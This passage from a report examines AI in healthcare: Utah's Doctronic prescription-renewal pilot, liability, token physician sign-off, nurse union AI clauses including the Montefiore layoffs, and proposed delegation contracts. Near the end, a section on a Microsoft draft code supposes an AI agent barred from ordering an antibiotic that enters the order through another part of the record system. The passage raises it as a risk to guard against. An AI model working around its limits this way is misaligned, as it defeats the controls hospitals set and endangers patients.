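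The agreement reduces physician review in stages. Physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a 10% sample, which would be a much weaker check than the agreement requires.

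About seven months into the pilot, every renewal still needed a physician's approval, so the results measure how often physicians agreed with the AI, not how it performs alone. In the first five months, Fierce Healthcare reports, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the first physician agreed in 91% of those cases. A second physician reviewed the rest, which raised the share of recommendations approved by at least one physician to 97%. Without physicians, about two in every 100 requests would have led to a renewal that neither reviewer found appropriate. The AI referred the other 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians considered nearly a third of those referrals too cautious.

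Doctronic's own physicians made these judgements, using information the AI had gathered. They could easily have missed a problem the AI never asked about. The state has begun an independent review.

An early status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. There are too few patients to detect rare harm. Even if none of the 250 patients in the first stage had a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

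Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That gives its staff some of the real authority that prescribers used to have, although state officials can change or end the pilot. Utah has expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots by the companies Legion, Nolla and August. Two large health systems have also signed on.

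### Who is liable for a renewal

Patients harmed by the software keep every legal remedy against Doctronic, which must also cover any claims against the state agencies that signed the agreement. Utah's licensing division has promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company follows the agreed rules. National Law Review describes the state's agreements of this kind as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

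Each renewal names a physician as the prescriber, though that physician may never deal with the patient. The division has agreed not to discipline physicians whose only part in a renewal was to be named on it. This avoids the usual asymmetry between accountability and authority, because the physician isn't disciplined for a decision the software made. But patients may think that the named physician has considered their case, and the agreement does not protect the physician from a private lawsuit.

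Responsibility moves towards the company as physicians withdraw. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that makers of medical AI face less liability while a human user is in control, and more as their systems reach judgements without supervision. Doctronic's liability is therefore likely to be clearest in the third stage, when most renewals will have no physician to share the blame. No court has yet tested these terms. According to slides from the State of Utah, the state's AI office still lists liability among the questions it has been asked to examine.

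### A decision or a signature

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because patients may otherwise stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they argued that the pilot was safe because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. That is a good defence of the first stage, but the pilot is meant to find out whether the state can do without this review. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory. The pilot had thus already shifted authority from physicians who advise on medical licensing to officials in the state's commerce department.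 The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

The best reason for requiring a human decision-maker is that a clinician can notice what the software has left out, and can lose a licence for failing to check. The patient also has someone to question. These benefits depend on the clinician examining the case. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. The company has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, the board is comparing the software with a standard of care that many patients don't receive.

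Health insurance shows how a doctor's signature can fail to protect anyone. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer had already picked out the claims by comparing diagnoses with treatments. Cigna disputed the account and said the process did not use AI. Nobody can review a medical history in 1.2 seconds, yet a licensed doctor had formally decided every case. Such a signature can leave a patient worse off than open automation would, because it makes the decision look as though a doctor had considered it.

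This is a strong argument against token review, but not against human judgement. A law that requires a person to decide could also require that they have enough time, access to the patient's record, and freedom to disagree without penalty. The EU's requirement that overseers have competence, training and authority comes closest to this. California's law at least specifies what the reviewer must consider. If an organisation can't provide these conditions, it would be more honest to let the software decide and make the organisation answer for the result.

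Regulators could check whether reviewers are making the decisions themselves. Utah already requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI. A high rate of agreement doesn't show that the physicians are still checking the AI's work, but the state could test this with planted errors like those Yin and colleagues propose.

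## Union contracts and hospital rules: the terms on which staff work with AI

A law can give someone the right to overrule software, but it rarely covers what happens to a nurse who does so. Hospitals and their staff settle that through contracts, policies and habit. The *social contract at work* is this set of written and unwritten terms on who decides, who may refuse, who is accountable and who is protected. In Henderson, the sepsis protocol and Nevada's nursing rules were written terms. Unwritten terms determined whether Adam Hart could refuse an order without damaging his standing with the charge nurse.

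Union contracts are good evidence of which terms mattered to staff and managers, because each side usually has to give something up to get what it wants, but they are weak evidence that the terms work. The public often sees only the union's summary, and the union has an incentive to overstate its gains.

### Staffing and judgement in Pittsburgh

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract on 26 October 2026. Their union, SEIU Healthcare Pennsylvania, represents about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at the hospital (Goldstein, 2026, *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*). According to the union, the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, which protects staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement.

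A staffing ratio limits how many patients each nurse looks after. Protecting ratios from AI presumably means the hospital can't install a monitoring camera or a charting program and then give each nurse more patients. This would protect jobs without banning layoffs, and compliance is easy to check because anyone can count the nurses and patients on a ward.

It is harder to say when a hospital has violated a nurse's clinical judgement. Disciplining a nurse for ignoring a wrong alert would probably count, but lowering the nurse's performance score might not. A policy that makes nurses respond to every alert but lets them decide on treatment might not count either. The union's summary doesn't mention advance notice of new tools, discipline for overriding them, or who is responsible if a nurse follows the software and a patient is harmed.

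AI was probably not the nurses' main concern. Staffing was a major issue in the talks, since the union said patient numbers were rising and patients were getting older and sicker. On 15 October, 99% of those voting authorised a strike. The contract also raises pay by nearly 16% on average. The hospital's owner welcomed the deal for its wages and benefits and did not mention AI. Managers may find it easier to accept an AI clause than a pay rise, because nobody yet knows what the clause will cost them.

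Nurses in Massachusetts have treated AI as competing with staff for funding. *MGB nurses rally outside AI forum ahead of strike vote* (Kuchno, 2026) describes how nurses at the Mass General Brigham hospitals gathered outside an AI event in September and urged their employer to invest in staff.

Unions are also learning from each other's contracts. Penn State Labor School's *Learning Collaborative on Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Healthcare Unions and Union Leaders* offers them a collection of clauses from healthcare agreements. This saves negotiators work, but it could spread a clause widely before anyone knows whether it helps.

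### Twelve jobs in the Bronx

AJMC's *Historic NYC Nursing Strike Ends With 3-Year Contract Wins* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 nurses at Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian returned to work after a 41-day strike. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), won AI safeguards from all three health systems. NYSNA described the safeguards at Mount Sinai as the first of their kind there, and Fortune (2026) reported the same of NewYork-Presbyterian. The union's public summaries leave out what the safeguards require.

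Within months, Montefiore eliminated the jobs of 12 utilisation review nurses, who read patients' records and make the case to insurers that care is medically necessary. They don't treat anyone, but a patient may go without an operation if nobody makes that case well. The timeline below combines accounts from Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, Prism (2026) and TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026).

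| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 January | The strike begins |
| February | The 12 nurses return and have to start using a tool from the company Datavant |
| 6 May | A union representative tells them the hospital plans to eliminate their positions |
| 28 May | The hospital sends letters giving 45 days' notice |
| 1 July | The union holds an online town hall and says the layoffs violate the contract |
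| 12 July | The layoffs take effect |

Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, told Prism that the nurses first thought the tool was there to clear the backlog from the strike. When the number of cases returned to normal, the hospital told them to keep using it.

Montefiore called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and denied having replaced workers with Datavant. It described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". It did not tell Prism whether the program uses AI, although Datavant calls it an AI platform on its website. Another nurse, Ajita Mathew, said managers had told staff that it wasn't AI. She said someone would click on the relevant parts of a patient's record to send them to the insurer, but managers did not make clear whether that would be a nurse or a machine.

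A contract clause on AI may not cover a program that the hospital says is not AI, and a clause on clinical judgement may not cover a program it calls nonclinical. Even if Montefiore is right that sending documents to an insurer involves no clinical judgement, using a program to do it can remove clinical judgement from the process if nobody now reads the record closely enough to argue for an unusual case. A clause that specified the decision and who must make it would avoid an argument about the technology. NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) reports that Shuler asked for something like this, a final review by a licensed nurse. The nurse would also need time to read the record, or she could end up signing without reading it, as doctors at Cigna reportedly did.

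### Whether the clause can be enforced

Shaiju Kalathil, a Montefiore nurse on the union's executive committee, said the layoffs violated the contract. Shirley Aldebol, who chairs the city council's labour committee, said respecting the contract meant holding a "meaningful discussion" about plans for AI. Her remark suggests the hospital may have promised to consult nurses but not to protect their jobs. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) argues that the contract does not meaningfully protect nurses against job losses from AI. The site is hostile to the union's leadership, but a contract that requires only discussion would fit its description.

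The clause did not delay the layoffs beyond the notice period. An arbitrator, a neutral person who settles contract disputes, might still find that the hospital should have consulted the nurses, but by then the department would have worked without them for months. The nurses would have been in a stronger position if the contract had required the hospital to consult them before it installed the tool in February, because the department had already been working the new way for about three months when the letters went out in May.

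Enforcement can be slow even when a clause is easy to check. In an earlier dispute, an arbitrator awarded intensive care nurses more than $270,000 because NewYork-Presbyterian had not met agreed staffing levels. Becker's Hospital Review's *NewYork-Presbyterian pushes back on 2 legal wins for union* reports that the hospital asked a federal court to overturn the award. The hospital argued that it had tried in good faith to hire more nurses and that the contract did not allow such a penalty. A later 2026 contract at NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist Hospital is meant to shorten these disputes. According to NYSNA, it stops the hospital from rejecting arbitrators, a tactic that had caused long delays. It also protects nurses' clinical judgement from AI.

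Montefiore is only one case, and LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx* describes it as one of the first AI-related layoffs the union has handled. The same clause may have discouraged other hospitals from similar plans, but there would be no public record of that.

### Staff who help choose the tools

The most detailed agreement on AI in US healthcare is between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how the two sides negotiated it in 2025. A subgroup of 17 union and 17 management representatives held six meetings of two or three days each between May and August. They used *interest-based bargaining*, in which each side explains what it needs before anyone proposes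 terms.

Under the agreement, a national task force of five union and five management members will discuss technology that affects several of Kaiser's regions, share information about planned tools and make recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of front-line staff and managers will also get training and support to propose their own uses for AI. The preamble states that AI should "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". It also promises staff a say at every stage and timely information about new monitoring technology. Kaiser's advice nurses say such technology has affected how they handle calls.

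The two sides disagreed most about when staff should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the start, when managers decide which problem a tool should solve. Managers replied that some plans were confidential and that many parts of Kaiser make decisions about technology. The agreement does not settle this dispute, but leaves the task force to work out a process for early involvement. Kochan and colleagues also found that both sides considered professional judgement essential but differed somewhat on what protecting it meant in practice. The Pittsburgh and New York clauses use much the same language and could hide the same disagreement.

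The researchers watched the talks closely but were not complete outsiders. Kochan had advised both sides before the negotiations, and Kaiser and the unions could comment on a draft of the study. The researchers attended some of the unions' private discussions but none of the managers'. They published the study before there were results to assess, so it explains how the parties reached an agreement but does not show whether the agreement has changed any decision about AI.

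An older Kaiser agreement may protect jobs better. Soon after their partnership began in 1997, Kaiser and its unions agreed on protections against layoffs caused by restructuring or technological change, and these still apply. Kochan and colleagues write that the protections were especially helpful when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. Because they cover technological change in general, nobody would have to prove that a program such as Datavant's is AI to invoke them.

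Employers can also consult staff without bargaining. Diaz (2026), in *The new voice in health system AI decisions*, reports that workers at Kaiser, HCA and Mayo Clinic help shape AI investments and tool design. At Kaiser, some of this influence comes from a negotiated agreement. Elsewhere, an employer can usually choose which staff to consult, and can stop consulting them. HCA nurses who complain about the scheduling software Timpani say they can't get its decisions changed, so helping to design some tools evidently doesn't give staff control over others.

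Brad Goettl of the American Nurses Enterprise told Hagland that a hospital redesigning emergency triage needs both a nurse informaticist and a nurse who works in triage. The informaticist can explain how an alert travels through the electronic record, and the triage nurse knows what it is like to receive one while assessing a patient. Goettl also said that some AI companies employ physicians but no nurses, and he worries that they give nurses tools that add work without solving a problem nurses have.

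His argument fits what happened at Duke, where nurses had to read each patient's record before phoning a doctor. The designers had not planned for this task, but a triage nurse might have predicted it. However, his argument is about making better tools, and managers could accept it in full and still decide alone whether to use them.

### Who can stop a deployment

Maher reports that Nancy Hagans, NYSNA's president, complained at a meeting about New York's hospitals that nurses are "not part of the decision making" on AI. The agreements in Pittsburgh, in New York and at Kaiser give nurses more influence than that, but none of their published terms lets staff stop a deployment. Kaiser's task force can only make recommendations, and with five members on each side, it may not always agree on them. Kochan and colleagues say its management members need to include the executives who decide on technology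 investments. Otherwise, the people who control the budget could ignore the task force's advice.

Unions can file a grievance, but at Montefiore this did not keep the nurses in their jobs during the dispute. They can also strike, but strikes are very hard on their members, and US contracts commonly prohibit them until the contract expires. A nurse may refuse a dangerous order for one patient, as Hart did, but the alert that prompted the order will still be in use for the next patient. The executives who buy a system are usually the people who can switch it off, and few of them see it in use on a ward.

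Giving every ward a veto over AI tools has risks. A sepsis alert that annoys nurses on one unit may still be saving lives, and staff might not see this. Staff may also have reason to reject a tool that threatens their jobs even if it helps patients. A temporary pause would be easier to justify. Nurses and doctors could suspend a tool after a specified event, such as a serious injury or a week of unusually frequent false alarms, and the hospital would then have to review the evidence before turning it back on.

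### A written permission for the software

*Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes setting out such conditions in a *delegation contract*, an internal record of what a system may do in one task, on what evidence, when it must stop and who renews the permission. Despite its name, it is not a legal agreement and would not prevent a patient from suing.

Holmström's main reason is that AI can be good at one step of a job and bad at the next, even when the two look alike. In his example, a system drafts replies to customers' billing questions, and an employee checks and sends them. The company then adds a button that sends a draft with one click, and later lets the system answer routine questions by itself. Each change looks small, but together they move the system from giving advice to making decisions, perhaps without anyone approving this. Holmström therefore wants a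 new authorisation each time a system gets more independence.

He distinguishes three levels of independence. At Tier 1 the system only advises. At Tier 2 it may carry out narrowly defined actions if specified checks pass. At Tier 3 it completes a class of routine actions without prior approval, while people monitor it and can withdraw its permission.

The table shows how a hospital might adapt the proposal to a sepsis alert in an emergency department. The entries are illustrative, and a real hospital would need to choose its own limits.

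| Part of the contract | What it settles | Entry for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The exact task | Warn staff about adults who may be developing sepsis; not for patients already receiving treatment for it |
| Permissions | What the system may and may not do | May read records, alert the nurse and doctor, and order one blood test under an approved standing order; may not order fluids or antibiotics |
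| Evidence | What it needs before acting | Vital signs less than an hour old and a score above the approved threshold; the alert lists the findings behind the score |
| Escalation | When it must stop and hand over to a person | Missing data, dialysis, or heart or kidney failure; also if a bedside nurse reports a specific danger |
| Autonomy | How much it does alone | Tier 2 for the blood test, Tier 1 for everything else |
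| Renewal | Who reviews the permission, and when | The department's medical and nursing directors, every six months and after any software update, serious incident or unexplained change in overrides; either can suspend it at once |

Under the escalation entry, Hart's warning would have sent the decision straight to a prescriber. The hospital would also have to say how soon the prescriber must come, since a nurse may be mistaken about a danger and delay can harm a patient with sepsis. The entry could pause the fluids while letting staff continue other treatment.

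The renewal entry depends on having enough cases to judge. Suppose a department gets 300 alerts a month and one in five is correct, as at Duke. The share of correct alerts would vary by chance between roughly 15% and 25% from month to month. Reviewers checking monthly would notice a fall to 10%, but could easily miss a fall to 17%. Cases the AI missed are harder to find, because someone has to search the records of patients who never set off an alert.

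Holmström's template names an accountable manager, which could reduce the mismatch between accountability and authority. If a nurse follows an alert that the system had written permission to give, the hospital could hardly claim that the nurse alone chose to trust it. But front-line staff have no part in approving the permission. Managers sign it, along with technical reviewers and legal or risk reviewers if the system is riskier or more independent. Front-line staff can read the terms, but in the billing example only the manager who owns the process or a risk reviewer may suspend the system. A hospital that copied this arrangement would have clearer records, but the same people would remain in charge.

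The proposal applies to any software that can act in an organisation's work, whether or not it uses AI, so the argument over Datavant's label would not arise. Holmström considers the contract necessary for safety-critical uses but says they also need stronger testing and formal controls. He illustrates the contract with an example but reports no trial of it in a hospital or anywhere else.

### Rules for the machine itself

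The terms above apply to people, but Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its own AI models, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than break a rule to finish it. When the article appeared, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

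These rules matter most for AI agents that can look for another way to finish a task after meeting a restriction. A simple sepsis alert can't do this. An agent that manages a patient's tests and drugs, if barred from ordering an antibiotic, might enter the order through a different part of the record system. A rule against such workarounds would help keep the limits in a delegation contract effective. Hospitals would still be wise to block the action technically, by letting the agent read the record but not write orders.

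An agent that stops monitoring a patient because it has reached the limit of its permission can also put the patient's life at risk, so someone has to know immediately. A hospital that requires agents to stop at that limit therefore needs to require them to alert a named person who is free to take over and has the skill to do so. Hagans asked, "What if the machines stop working?", and wondered how nurses would go back to monitoring patients themselves. The dosimetrists who slowed down after months with RadPlan had the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

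Keeping AI under human control also leaves open which person controls it. In Henderson, the charge nurse wanted to follow the alert and Hart did not, so even a machine that always obeyed people would have needed a rule for whose instruction came first. The hospital has to decide whether a bedside nurse may order a shutdown, even if Microsoft trains the model to accept one.

### What each clause is for

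The table matches the kinds of terms to the problems they address. "None yet" marks those with no evidence so far that they work.

| Term | Problem it addresses | Where it appears | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection of clinical judgement | Staff follow software they believe is wrong | Allegheny General, Brooklyn Methodist, Kaiser | None yet |
| No discipline for overriding software in good faith | Staff comply because they fear punishment | None of the published summaries | None yet |
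| Protection of staffing ratios from AI | Managers use software as a reason to give each nurse more patients | Allegheny General | None yet for AI; an arbitrator enforced an older staffing clause, but the hospital challenged the award |
| Discussion before new tools arrive | Staff learn of a tool only when it changes or replaces their work | Kaiser; apparently Montefiore | None yet; the layoffs at Montefiore went ahead |
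| Protection from layoffs due to any new technology | Staff lose jobs while the parties argue over what counts as AI | Kaiser | Some, from the introduction of electronic records; none yet for AI |
| Front-line staff help choose and adapt tools | Tools add work or don't fit the job | Kaiser, HCA, Mayo Clinic | Some, from Duke, where staff complaints led to fewer pointless calls |
| Hospital can't reject arbitrators | Disputes outlast the decision they are about | Brooklyn Methodist | None yet |
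| Delegation contract | Software gains authority that nobody approved | Holmström's proposal | None yet |
| Model accepts shutdown and fails a task rather than break a rule | Software works around its limits | Microsoft's draft code | None yet |
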